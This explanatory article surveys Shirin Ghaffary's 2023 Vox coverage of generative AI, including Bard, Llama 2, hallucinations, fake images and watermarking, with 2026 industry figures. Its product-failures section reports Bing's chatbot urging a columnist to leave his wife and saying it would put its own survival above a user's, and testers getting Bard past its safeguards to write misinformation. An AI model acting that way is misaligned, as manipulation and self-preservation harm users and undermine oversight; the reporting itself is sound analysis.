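# Shirin Ghaffary's Vox reporting on generative AI and the AI risk debate

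## Who Shirin Ghaffary is and what she covered at Vox

Shirin Ghaffary is a technology journalist who worked from 2017 to 2023 for Recode, a technology news site that became the technology section of the US news site Vox. In 2023, her last year there, she wrote at least four articles about artificial intelligence (AI). They cover Google's chatbot Bard, fake images, Meta's decision to give away a powerful AI model, and the money and excitement around chatbots. The San Francisco company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months scientists and executives were publicly warning that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Ghaffary's articles show how a mainstream reporter assigned to cover social media presented these risks when they first reached a wide public.

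### Labour, social media and two podcast seasons

Ghaffary joined Recode in 2017, according to Champions Speakers Agency, after working for BuzzFeed News and for Elementum, a start-up that made business software. Her early beat was labour and technology. Roush (2019) reported in *Ghaffary to cover social media for Recode* that Recode had made her a senior reporter in December 2019, covering social media and the big technology companies. Vox narrowed her beat with her next promotion, announcing on 27 October 2021 that she would be a senior correspondent on social media policy and its intersection with politics. The editors credited her with news stories, investigative features and analysis on social media platforms, large technology companies and labour movements in the industry.

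She also co-hosted *Land of the Giants*, a narrative podcast from Vox's owner, Vox Media, about large technology companies. Her co-host for the third season, *The Google Empire* (2021), was Alex Kantrowitz, the founder of the publication Big Technology. The season began on 16 February and followed Google from its idealistic beginnings to worldwide power. Vox Media announced seven episodes. A year later she hosted a seven-episode season on Meta, the owner of Facebook, with Alex Heath of The Verge. Podcast Business Journal's *Giants Season Focuses on Facebook* (2022) lists among the interviewees Nick Clegg, then Meta's top policy executive, and Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, as well as critics from outside the company. Google and Meta are also the subjects of two of her four AI articles.

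Vox does not seem to have made AI her official beat. The biography with her July 2023 article, *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model*, still describes her as a correspondent "covering the social media industry". She then left for Bloomberg News. Matter's *Media on the Move* (2023) lists her as starting there in September as a reporter on AI ethics and policy, with a weekly AI newsletter. Fortune's page of her syndicated stories, *Shirin Ghaffary*, lists Bloomberg articles on AI companies up to August 2026.

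### The vocabulary of the debate

Ghaffary usually explained a term in half a sentence. In her first AI article, which Low (2023) reposted on a blog as *The Reason Generative AI Could Actually Be Silicon Valley's Next Big Thing*, she defined generative AI as AI "that can create original content", such as essays, art and software code. A generative system produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Many older systems sorted or scored existing material, such as spam filters that label emails and social network ranking systems that order posts.

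The chatbots of 2023 ran on large language models. To build one, developers have a program repeatedly predict the next word in passages from a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each attempt, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more probable. When someone types a question, the finished model calculates which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Google described Bard in much the same way in a blog post quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot*. Most of these models use a design called the transformer (the "T" in ChatGPT), which Google researchers invented and published. In July, Ghaffary explained it as a network that tracks relationships between parts of its data, such as the words in a sentence.

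This procedure explains both the fluency of chatbots and their best-known fault, which is making things up. After "the capital of France is", the most likely next word is by far "Paris", which is also true. On a more obscure question, the model still produces a likely-sounding continuation, even if its training text didn't contain the answer. Engineers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. Halpern (2023), writing in The New Yorker, gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted that the singer Billie Eilish had performed at that year's Super Bowl halftime show.

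Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. ChatGPT was not AGI in this sense, and in 2023 researchers disagreed about whether any system ever would be. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognitive science, told Ghaffary that the field had no agreed criteria for declaring a machine fully intelligent.

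Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument for it is that AGI, a system more capable than people, might pursue an aim people did not intend, and they might be unable to stop it. In her July article, Ghaffary mentioned one such scenario, in which an AI outsmarts humans and releases a biological weapon, but described these scenarios as hypothetical.

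AI-ethics critics are researchers and advocates who prioritize present harms such as bias, misinformation, labour abuses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team until, by their account, the company pushed them out. Ghaffary's March article reports their concern that Google was censoring their critique of bias in large language models. That critique doesn't depend on any assumption about AGI, because it concerns systems already in use. Someone can accept it whether or not they take the risk of extinction seriously. AI-ethics critics and people worried about extinction mainly disagree about which danger should get attention and regulation first.

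### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The events that Ghaffary was writing about followed one another quickly:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which Vanity Fair's *Writers Block* (2023) ranked as the most "frighteningly proficient" of the new writing tools.
- Early February 2023: Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu all announce search chatbots in the same week. The popularity of ChatGPT had set off the rush, according to Associated Press' *AI search engines can now chat with us, but glitches abound* (2023).
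- February 2023: Meta releases its first Llama model to researchers only. Soon afterwards it leaks on the message board 4chan.
- Late March 2023: Google opens Bard to some adult users in the United States and Britain.
- End of March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes the pause letter. It asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. WNYC Studios' *Unpacking the Hype About the Thrills and Dangers of AI* includes a news report that counts more than 1,000 signatories.
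- 10 May 2023: Google presents 25 AI products at its annual developer conference and shows how AI will change its search engine, as Albergotti (2023) reported in *Google's AI search is over*.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Four articles in five months

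Ghaffary's known AI articles for Vox start about three months after ChatGPT's release:

- Early March 2023: "Silicon Valley's AI frenzy isn't just another crypto craze", on whether the excitement about generative AI had more behind it than earlier technology fashions. AllSides, a site that sorts news by political leaning, listed it on 7 March as analysis.
- March 2023: an article on Google's Bard, which she found drier and less controversial than Microsoft's Bing chatbot.
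- June 2023: "What will stop AI from flooding the internet with fake images?", on technology companies' attempts to deal with AI-made pictures. ArnoldIT's *Handwaving at Light Speed* (2023) commented on it on 13 June.
- 28 July 2023: "Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model", on whether companies should share their models or keep them closed.

The first article came out before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so its passage on existential risk drew on what people in the industry were already telling reporters and audiences. Both documents were public by the time the June and July articles appeared.

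The July article combined her old subject with her new one. A week earlier, Meta had released Llama 2, a large language model that some technologists considered comparable to ChatGPT. Other companies could use it for free to build their own chatbots, while OpenAI and Google kept the workings of their best models private. Ghaffary asked which practice was better for society. She also pointed out that Llama 2 was less open than the label "open source" suggested. Meta withheld the training data, which researchers say they need to measure bias, and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use the model.

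Ghaffary's sources who favoured openness gave several reasons. Anton Troynikov, co-founder of the start-up Chroma, valued the privacy, because a medical practice could run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company. Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that independent researchers need to study a model from the inside to audit it properly. She also pointed to the speed of outside work. Within about a week, Stability AI had built a version of Llama 2 that beat the original in some tests. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned of a "monoculture" in which thousands of apps depend on GPT-4 and a trick that defeats its safeguards works against all of them.

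For the case against openness, Ghaffary quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told The Verge that sharing a technology as powerful as AGI would be a bad idea. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told the US Senate that regulators would find it easier to watch the most advanced work if few organisations did it. OpenAI sold access to a closed model, so both men had a commercial interest in this position. Meta had no less of an interest in openness, since, as Ghaffary noted, outside engineers would improve its models at little cost to the company.

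Much of this disagreement arises because Troynikov and Rajani were talking about Llama 2, while Sutskever was talking about a system that did not yet exist. Altman's proposal would accommodate both views, since he suggested requiring a government licence only for models above certain capability thresholds. Some supporters of open source seemed to Ghaffary to agree. The proposal leaves open where to set the thresholds and who would notice that a model had passed one before thousands of people downloaded it, after which the developer could not recall it.

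The article describes one recorded case of harm from an open model. After the first Llama leaked, users built chatbots from it that produced racial slurs and, in some cases, scenes of graphic violence. The case shows that people will make a model produce offensive content once they have a copy, but it provides little evidence about greater dangers. On misinformation, Narayanan countered that bad actors had never found it hard to write falsehoods, only to spread them and persuade people, and that AI had not made those steps easier. His argument does not apply to biological weapons, where the knowledge itself might be scarce.

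Ghaffary thought nobody could yet say with certainty when a model would be too powerful to share, but she saw "clear benefits" in having more people think about the technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, recommended Vox's article two days later as "a balanced view". His praise should not count for much because he had a stake in the dispute, but it does suggest that one side recognised its own position in her account.

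### Who else at Vox wrote about AI

Ghaffary's colleagues at Vox also covered the subject, and readers can easily mistake their work for hers. Vox covered existential risk mainly in Future Perfect, a section that its editor, Walsh (2024), describes as covering policies, people and innovations that could make the future better. Kelsey Piper wrote for it. According to EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good), she joined Vox in September 2018 and had published more than 300 articles by August 2022. Her topics included forecasting, pandemics, global catastrophic risk and human extinction.

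Piper had been writing about threats to humanity for years when ChatGPT appeared. Ghaffary came to the subject by covering the companies and their products. In March 2023, she wrote that the idea that AI could end the human race might seem far-fetched but, "as my colleague Kelsey Piper wrote", was increasingly plausible to the people building the technology.

People also confuse the bylines on Vox's articles about fake images. *How unbelievably realistic fake images could take over the internet*, published on 30 March 2023, is by Morrison, a senior reporter who had covered antitrust and the regulation of large technology companies since 2021. It describes how convincing the images from generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney had become. Ghaffary wrote about the subject in June, after a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market, and asked what the companies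 were doing about it.

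## Market figures and industry interviews on the rush to release AI

Ghaffary's first AI article, "Silicon Valley's AI frenzy isn't just another crypto craze", came out just after enthusiasm had faded for crypto (digital currencies and tokens), Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet around them) and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds entered through headsets). In the text that Low reposted, Ghaffary granted that there was "plenty of inflated hype" about generative AI too, but she thought that for many people it was already much more real than Web3 or the metaverse had ever been.

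### Adoption and investment

Her main reason was that millions of people were using it. People could see what ChatGPT did without buying a headset or opening a crypto wallet. She cited Morgan Stanley's figure that ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days, compared with 2.5 months for Instagram and two years for Twitter. She was most convinced by who was using it. Students were using it to cheat on essay exams, job seekers to avoid writing cover letters, and BuzzFeed to produce listicles.

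The comparison with Instagram makes ChatGPT's growth look somewhat more impressive than it was, because Instagram started in 2010 as an iPhone app, whereas anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT for free in 2022. The figure of a million users in five days also reflects curiosity, and it doesn't show how many of them came back. Ghaffary's examples are better evidence, because a student who hands in a generated essay has found a use for the tool. She added that billions more people would soon meet generative AI in Gmail and Microsoft Word, but people who find a new button in their email haven't asked for it. Quick adoption also doesn't make a product safe. If it has faults, more people run into them, and Ghaffary warned that the chatbots companies were releasing to the masses still made factual errors.

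She then turned to investment. According to the research firm CB Insights, investors put more than $2.6 billion into generative AI start-ups in 2022, a record, through 110 deals. The firm's figures for 2021, as reported by the news site Science & Enterprise, were $1.55 billion and 105 deals. The number of deals had hardly changed, but the average deal had grown from about $15 million to $24 million. Of the 250 companies that CB Insights identified, 33 percent had not sold shares to outside investors. Investment reflects the returns investors expect, and they had also expected high returns from crypto.

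Small companies also faced the cost of training. "It's a sport of kings," said Sridhar Ramaswamy, the head of the search start-up Neeva. Ghaffary reported that training a single model might cost $500 million by 2030, a figure that comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The research group estimated the computing cost of the final training runs of 124 notable systems published between 2009 and 2022, and found that this cost had roughly tripled every year. Extending the trend to the start of 2030 gives $500 million for an average notable system, with a 90 percent range from $90 million to $3 billion.

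Ghaffary left out the range. She also attributed the increase to the growing volume of data on the internet, whereas Epoch AI had calculated it from trends in computing power and chip prices. The forecast was less certain than it appeared in her article. When the group fitted a separate trend to the 25 largest systems, it forecast a cost of only $80 million for 2030, less than its forecast for an average system, and noted that the two trends could not both continue for long. Training costs for the largest models have since grown much faster than that second trend. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, estimate that they almost triple each year.

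### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google employed some of the world's leading AI scientists, but until 2023 the public could see little of their work apart from research papers. In Ghaffary's account, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft changed that. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, nearly four times the investment CB Insights had counted for all generative AI start-ups in 2022. In February it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to Bing, its search engine. Ghaffary's colleague Morrison wrote after the launch that Microsoft had taken the lead. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hoped Google would respond. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he told The Verge.

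Douglas Eck, a research director in Google's Brain team, defended the company's pace, telling Recode that it had chosen "to move relatively slowly" with releases. He said history would show whether that was right. Ghaffary thought there was good reason for the caution, given the biased output and scams that such systems made possible. She also reported that Google was under immense pressure and would release Bard within weeks. Google began releasing it later that month, and many more AI products followed in May. Eck's description therefore fits the years before ChatGPT better than the months after it, and it was convenient for a company that had fallen behind. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, so it had commercial as well as ethical reasons not to rush out a chatbot that got facts wrong.

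Meta, which was further behind with AI in its main products, released its Llama 2 model for free in July. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release lets more developers build with a technology and more people find and fix its flaws. Ghaffary added that cutting-edge models could cost tens of millions of dollars to create and maintain, so researchers welcomed one they could study without paying. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told her that the whole industry grew out of a culture of sharing knowledge.

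OpenAI had once shared more itself, a practice Sutskever called "flat-out wrong" in February 2023. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, told Ghaffary that to address fears of misuse, staff had tested Llama 2 with prompts likely to produce harmful output, trained it further to reduce such behaviour and issued rules against illegal uses. Ghaffary expected such rules to be hard to enforce, which seems right, since people can run the model on their own computers without sending requests through Meta. Zuckerberg announced Llama 2 with a photograph of himself and Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, was also OpenAI's main backer.

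### Sources with a stake, and Doctorow's objection

Most of the enthusiasm in the March article comes from people who stood to profit from AI. Sandhya Venkatachalam compared recent progress in AI to the creation of the internet, and Ghaffary noted in the same passage that Venkatachalam's firm, Khosla Ventures, had invested early in OpenAI. James Currier's firm, NFX, had invested in eight generative AI companies. When Ghaffary asked him whether there was a risk in overhyping the technology, he replied that people in Silicon Valley "like drinking the Kool Aid" and that they should. His answer is a good reason to discount what investors told her.

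Jasper, a start-up that generates marketing copy, said it had made $35 million in revenue in 2021 and had close to 100,000 paying customers. It would not disclose its costs, so Ghaffary wrote that it was unclear whether it made a profit. Most of the founders she met had only an idea or a rough demo. She also cited a venture capital firm's 2019 finding that 40 percent of Europe's "AI startups" did not really use AI in their main business.

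Ghaffary took her adoption figures from Morgan Stanley and did not question the bank. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, questioned it two days after AllSides listed her article, in an essay on his blog, Pluralistic, that doesn't mention her. *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* pointed out that the bank had promoted crypto throughout 2021 and 2022 and was now calling AI a $6 trillion opportunity. Ben Waber, the head of a workplace analytics company, had also noticed the shift from crypto to AI. He told Christopher Mims of The Wall Street Journal that AI's promoters had "just rebranded themselves", according to an extract in *Artificial Intelligence Supplants Crypto, Web3, and the Metaverse*.

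Doctorow thought that AI, like blockchain (the record-keeping technology behind crypto), was a solution in search of a problem. He granted that BuzzFeed could automate its quizzes and Spotify could offer an AI disc jockey, but he did not think such uses added up to another internet. He argued that large companies were inflating the AI bubble themselves, whereas the internet of the 1990s had let newcomers frighten them. He described ChatGPT as sophisticated but unreliable autocomplete. Among other evidence, he cited a test by Matthew Salganik of Princeton, who had tried using ChatGPT to help review a colleague's paper and found the tool no use at all.

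The crypto past of AI's promoters is a reason to distrust them, but it is weak evidence about the product. Doctorow and Ghaffary agreed on the facts more than their headlines suggest. Both mentioned BuzzFeed and saw that large companies had the advantage. Ghaffary was impressed by how many people had found a use for ChatGPT, but Doctorow was struck that each use seemed to be worth so little. Most of that use was free in March 2023, so neither could show what people would pay.

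By the end of the year, Doctorow (2023) had refined his argument in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, distinguishing bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that don't. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *What Kind of Bubble Is AI?*, he wrote that crypto had left some programmers trained in Rust and "a lot of bad digital art". He argued that large AI models were expensive to build and, more importantly, to run, so AI could be useful and still be a bubble if customers paid less than it cost to serve them.

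### The figures in 2026

In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that over 100 million of them (about one in twelve) were paying, according to the Chinese news site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Growth was slower than OpenAI had planned. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

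Comparisons with older products are still unreliable. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time to a billion users at six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half. The second figure is right, because Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012.

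ChatGPT is now a serious rival to Google for answering people's questions. It handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager. The figure is rough because OpenAI chose the definition of "search-like".

Customers also spend so much on AI that it is hard to see it as a solution in search of a problem. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) shows that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. One possible explanation in the paper is the arrival of capable coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks for their users. In 2023, Ghaffary had mentioned writing code among the uses of generative AI, while Doctorow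 had left it out.

Annualised revenue figures depend on the accounting method. In September 2026 several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion, but it was $50 billion by the company's usual accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the gap to sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

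Doctorow's question about costs is still open. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, although the ratio had improved since the previous quarter. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. But it has committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, so it can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps raising money.

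So far investors have been willing to supply it. Ghaffary had reported Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic as one of the biggest investments in the field. In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.34 billion in its initial public offering, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The banks that handled the sale then bought more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion.

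The money has also become more concentrated. Dominguez (2026) reported in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* that AI companies took 82.7 percent of the $515.8 billion that went into American venture deals in the first nine months of 2026. Worldwide, investors put more money into fewer deals, an extreme form of the pattern in the 2022 figures. Ramaswamy's "sport of kings" remark and Doctorow's complaint that AI would favour companies with enormous resources both still look right. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups, but they grew with money from Microsoft and Google.

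Ghaffary was right to distinguish AI from crypto in her headline. Crypto never attracted a billion weekly users who wanted help with their work. But neither her argument nor the 2026 figures rule out a financial bubble, because investors can overpay for a useful technology, as they did for internet companies in the 1990s.

### Jobs

Ghaffary mentioned the risk to jobs several times in her March article, but only briefly. She named job loss among the possible harms of generative AI, counted the threat to people's "livelihood or autonomy" as one of three kinds of risk, and wrote that AI could cause economic instability by "replacing jobs at an unpredictable scale". She gave no estimate and quoted no labour economist. Doctorow, who thought much less of the technology, was more definite about its effect on workers. He expected employers to use it to push down wages, and gave the example of voice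 actors who had to begin recording sessions for games companies by granting the right to train AI on their voices. Employers can push down wages this way even if AI does the work badly, as long as they believe it can replace workers or use that threat in negotiations.

Testing the two warnings therefore requires different evidence. If Ghaffary's is right, employment would fall in the occupations that AI can do. Doctorow's could come true while everyone keeps their job, through lower pay or worse contracts. The revenue figures can't show whether either warning is right, because one company may buy a coding agent to replace a programmer and another to get more work from the programmers it has. You and Bye consider it an open question whether agents will move beyond coding and automate office work broadly, which would put many more jobs at risk.

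## Product tests and recorded failures

Ghaffary's March 2023 article sorted the risks of generative AI into three categories: factual errors, offensive content, and AI taking over people's "livelihood or autonomy". The third was mostly a forecast. For the first two, she pointed to products people were already using, and she added some examples of deliberate misuse.

### Factual errors

One of her examples was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insisted that the second Avatar film was not yet in cinemas, even though the film had opened in December 2022 and the chatbot could search an up-to-date index of the web. Such a chatbot runs a search, adds the results to the user's question and predicts a reply to the combined text. The results give the model better material, but they don't guarantee that the reply will agree with them.

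Ghaffary next wrote, incorrectly, that Google's demonstration of Bard had given a wrong answer about who invented the first telescope. Her mistake is in the copy of the article that Low posted on 7 March, which would not show any later correction by Vox. Bard's actual error, according to Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT vs Google Bard*, was to credit the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. *The Ad for Google's New AI Chatbot* notes that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took that image in 2004. Ghaffary's broader point still holds, because Bard did get a fact about a telescope wrong. When Tom's Guide put the same question to Bing and Bard a month after the demonstration, both repeated the error, although it was famous by then.

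Ghaffary also mentioned CNET, a technology publication that published plagiarism and misinformation when it tried to automate some of its financial columns. This was more serious than a wrong answer about a film, because readers might act on financial advice from a publication they trusted. Ghaffary said chatbots are wrong "a lot", but a handful of cases can't show how often.

Melanie Mitchell told Ghaffary that chatbots could not tell whether something was true or false, and that she was not sure this would be "so easy to fix". Her doubt was reasonable, because their made-up answers result from the way language models work.

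The problem continued in 2026. In May, the filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is true. A week later, after an inquiry from The New York Times, he acknowledged that it contained several false or misattributed quotations that AI had made up. He said he had marked the claims that came from AI and sent them to a fact-checker. ABC 17 News reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had wrongly told users that AI-made pictures and videos of the war in Iran were real.

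These are isolated cases too, and models have improved enormously since 2023. They have become most reliable in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and developers can reward the model for being right. A computer can't automatically check what someone said in an interview, so Mitchell's prediction that the problem would be harder than some people thought has held up for facts of this kind. But today's models can distinguish true from false to some extent.

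### Offensive content

Ghaffary's example of bias was Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into illustrated portraits and sexualised the women even when they had not asked for it. Chandra (2024), in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, explains that image generators do this because they learn from pictures collected from the internet, which has far more sexualised images of women than of men, and far more pictures of men than of women in professional roles.

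The best-known case was a two-hour conversation between Bing's chatbot and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. According to Smithsonian magazine, it also described a "shadow self" that would want to hack computers and spread misinformation. The chatbot told a student who had published some of its internal rules that, if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

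Ghaffary introduced the Roose conversation as an example of intentional misuse, which doesn't quite fit, since Roose was testing the chatbot and was "deeply unsettled" by the result. A few lines later she drew a better distinction, between scammers who use AI to manipulate people and chatbots that manipulate people without anyone intending it. The transcript is poor evidence that Bing wanted anything, because a model trained on human writing, including science fiction, can continue a conversation about dark desires as a story would. But the transcript does show that Microsoft had released a chatbot whose behaviour in long conversations it did not control. A lonely or distressed user might have taken the messages more seriously than a columnist did.

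### Bard and the cost of caution

Google opened Bard to the public about five weeks after the Roose conversation. Ghaffary found it "noticeably more dry and uncontroversial" than Bing's chatbot. A Google employee who had tested Bard agreed that it was "definitely more dull" and did not know anyone who had made it say "unhinged things". The employee spoke anonymously because Google did not allow staff to talk to the press.

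Other reporters had similar experiences. According to Smithsonian magazine, Bard refused to tell The Verge how to make mustard gas and refused Bloomberg's request to write as a Sandy Hook conspiracy theorist. Digital Trends' *Google Bard avoids the critical flaws of Bing Chat* described Bard as already more refined and useful than Bing, which had argued relentlessly with the reviewer. An Associated Press reporter whose test appeared in Fortune (2023) thought Google had probably made Bard tame on purpose, to protect its reputation for trustworthiness.

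A company can make a chatbot cautious by training it to decline certain subjects, blocking some of its output or discouraging it from playing characters. These measures prevent harmful replies, but also useful or entertaining ones. Bard tended not to give medical, legal or financial advice, which kept good advice from people as well as bad. When the reviewer in Creative Collaboration's *Google's AI chatbot Bard gives drab answers* (2023) asked for the start of a scary fireside story, Bard offered a flat line about seeing something in the woods, while OpenAI's models were far more inventive. Chandra describes a similar trade-off for image generators, where strictly filtering the training pictures can reduce the quality and variety of the results.

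Being careful about a chatbot's tone does little to make it more accurate. The Google employee told Ghaffary that Bard would still "say false things or just copy text verbatim", the same two problems CNET had. A dull chatbot may even mislead people more easily, because its errors sound as sober as its correct answers.

### What a short test can establish

Roose needed only one conversation to prove that Bing could produce disturbing messages, but no number of harmless conversations could prove that Bard never would. If a chatbot writes something alarming in one conversation out of a hundred, a reporter who has 20 conversations with it has about an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate, a company that hosts a million conversations a day would have about 10,000 alarming ones daily.

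The result also depends on the wording of the question and on chance, because a chatbot picks each word partly at random. Bard showed users up to three drafts of an answer. The Creative Collaboration reviewer asked Bard and two OpenAI models to name the world's most populous country in a very short answer. Bard's answer was India, but one of its three drafts gave China. Both OpenAI models gave China every time. The reviewer also got blunt answers from Bard about fetal pain and the future of the Palestinian territories. He agreed with Vox that Bard was dry, but not that it was uncontroversial.

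Testers easily got Bard to produce misinformation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked it to write about the "great reset" conspiracy theory in the voice of a far-right website's owner. TechCentral (2023) reported that Bard produced 13 detailed paragraphs about a plot by global elites to reduce the population. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also got Bard to produce false narratives, and its head of research told Fortune (2023) that the safety features were easy to work around. NewsGuard sells protection from misinformation and the Center campaigns against it, so both had an interest in finding it, but anyone could repeat their tests.

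Ghaffary's judgement is consistent with these results. She described what an ordinary user would probably see, while NewsGuard and the campaign group looked for the worst output a determined user could get. Neither kind of test could reveal what Google already knew. Bloomberg later reviewed internal documents and spoke to 18 current and former employees, one of whom had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, according to Android Authority. Ghaffary's anonymous employee gave her readers some of this inside knowledge, but one person's impression could not show how widespread the worries were.

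### Cloned voices and fake images

Ghaffary's clearest example of misuse in March was a reporter who had cloned his own voice with an audio generator, phoned his bank and got into his account. The test showed that a cloned voice could defeat one bank's security check, but the reporter had the advantage of knowing his own personal details, and the test didn't measure how often criminals succeeded.

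In June she turned to fake images. On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building had spread on social media with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. West Hawaii Today (2023) reported that the stock market dipped briefly before police and fire officials in Arlington, Virginia, said that nothing had happened. The picture was a poor fake. ABC News' *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* points out that a streetlamp stood both in front of and behind a barrier, and that the building did not look like the Pentagon. The picture spread because accounts with verification badges shared it, which supports Narayanan's view that spreading a falsehood is harder than making one.

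Ghaffary acknowledged that crude photo editing had fooled people long before generative AI. In a passage quoted by ArnoldIT, she argued that the new tools had "supercharged" the problem by making it easier and cheaper to produce realistic fakes in large numbers. Later figures support her point about quantity. When OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new image generator in 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, according to USENIX, an association for computing researchers.

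She also cited a prediction by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI might create or edit as much as 90 percent of online content by 2026. That figure is a poor measure of deception, because "edit" could include a phone automatically brightening a photo.

### Watermarks and provenance metadata

The June article covered remedies that technology companies were developing, including watermarks, disclosure labels and records of where a picture came from. A month later, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop reliable ways to tell people when content was AI-generated.

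A watermark can be a visible logo or an invisible pattern in the image. To make an invisible one, the generator changes the pixels in a way that people don't notice but a matching detector recognises. Google released such a system, SynthID, in August 2023. Meta said its own version would survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots, but Google admitted SynthID was not "foolproof" against extreme manipulation, according to GZERO Media's *Can watermarks stop AI deception?*. Heavy editing can distort the pattern until the detector no longer finds it. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may also be able to switch the watermark off.

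Provenance metadata is a record attached to an image file that can show which camera or program made the picture and how people edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs it with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the signed one, and a checking tool can report the change.

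This record is easy to lose, although Adobe's version would supposedly stay with a file forever, according to ArnoldIT. A screenshot copies the picture without the record. Chandra notes that most social networks remove metadata from uploaded images, largely for privacy, because it can reveal where someone took a photograph. If a person edits the image in a program that does not support the standard, the record shows only the original. The checking site then displays a "missing" or "incomplete" marker, as Popular Science's *Google wants to fight deepfakes with a special badge* explains. A missing record doesn't prove that an image is fake, since a genuine photograph from an older camera doesn't have one.

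Detection software looks for signs of AI in the picture itself and needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator. But social networks compress nearly everything people upload, and Chandra reports that when the investigative group Bellingcat tested one detection tool, its accuracy fell sharply on compressed realistic images.

None of these methods would necessarily have stopped the Pentagon picture. ABC News could not determine where it came from, and a watermark would have helped only if the generator had added one and the social network had checked for it before the picture spread.

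### Labelling in 2026

The companies have kept part of their promise. Anyone can now upload a suspicious picture to Gemini, Bard's successor, and ask whether it contains Google's SynthID watermark, as PolitiFact (2026) explained in a guide to fake images of the war in Iran. A positive result is strong evidence that Google's tools made or altered the picture, but if Gemini finds no watermark, the picture could still have come from another company's generator.

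The same guide describes fake pictures of captured American soldiers that people shared on X even though a label, the Gemini logo, was still visible in the corner. ArnoldIT had predicted in 2023 that labels would have little effect on people who already wanted to believe what they saw. The introduction to The Verge's interview about C2PA, *Reality is losing the deepfake war*, goes further and suggests that labelling may never restore a shared sense of what is real.

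Viewers have also lost some of the clues that exposed earlier fakes. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, told ABC 17 News that advice on spotting fakes from even a few months earlier was no longer useful, because people in AI images now rarely have extra fingers or misplaced limbs. The Pentagon picture was clumsy, and a better fake would be easy to make today, so viewers depend more on labels that social networks often remove.

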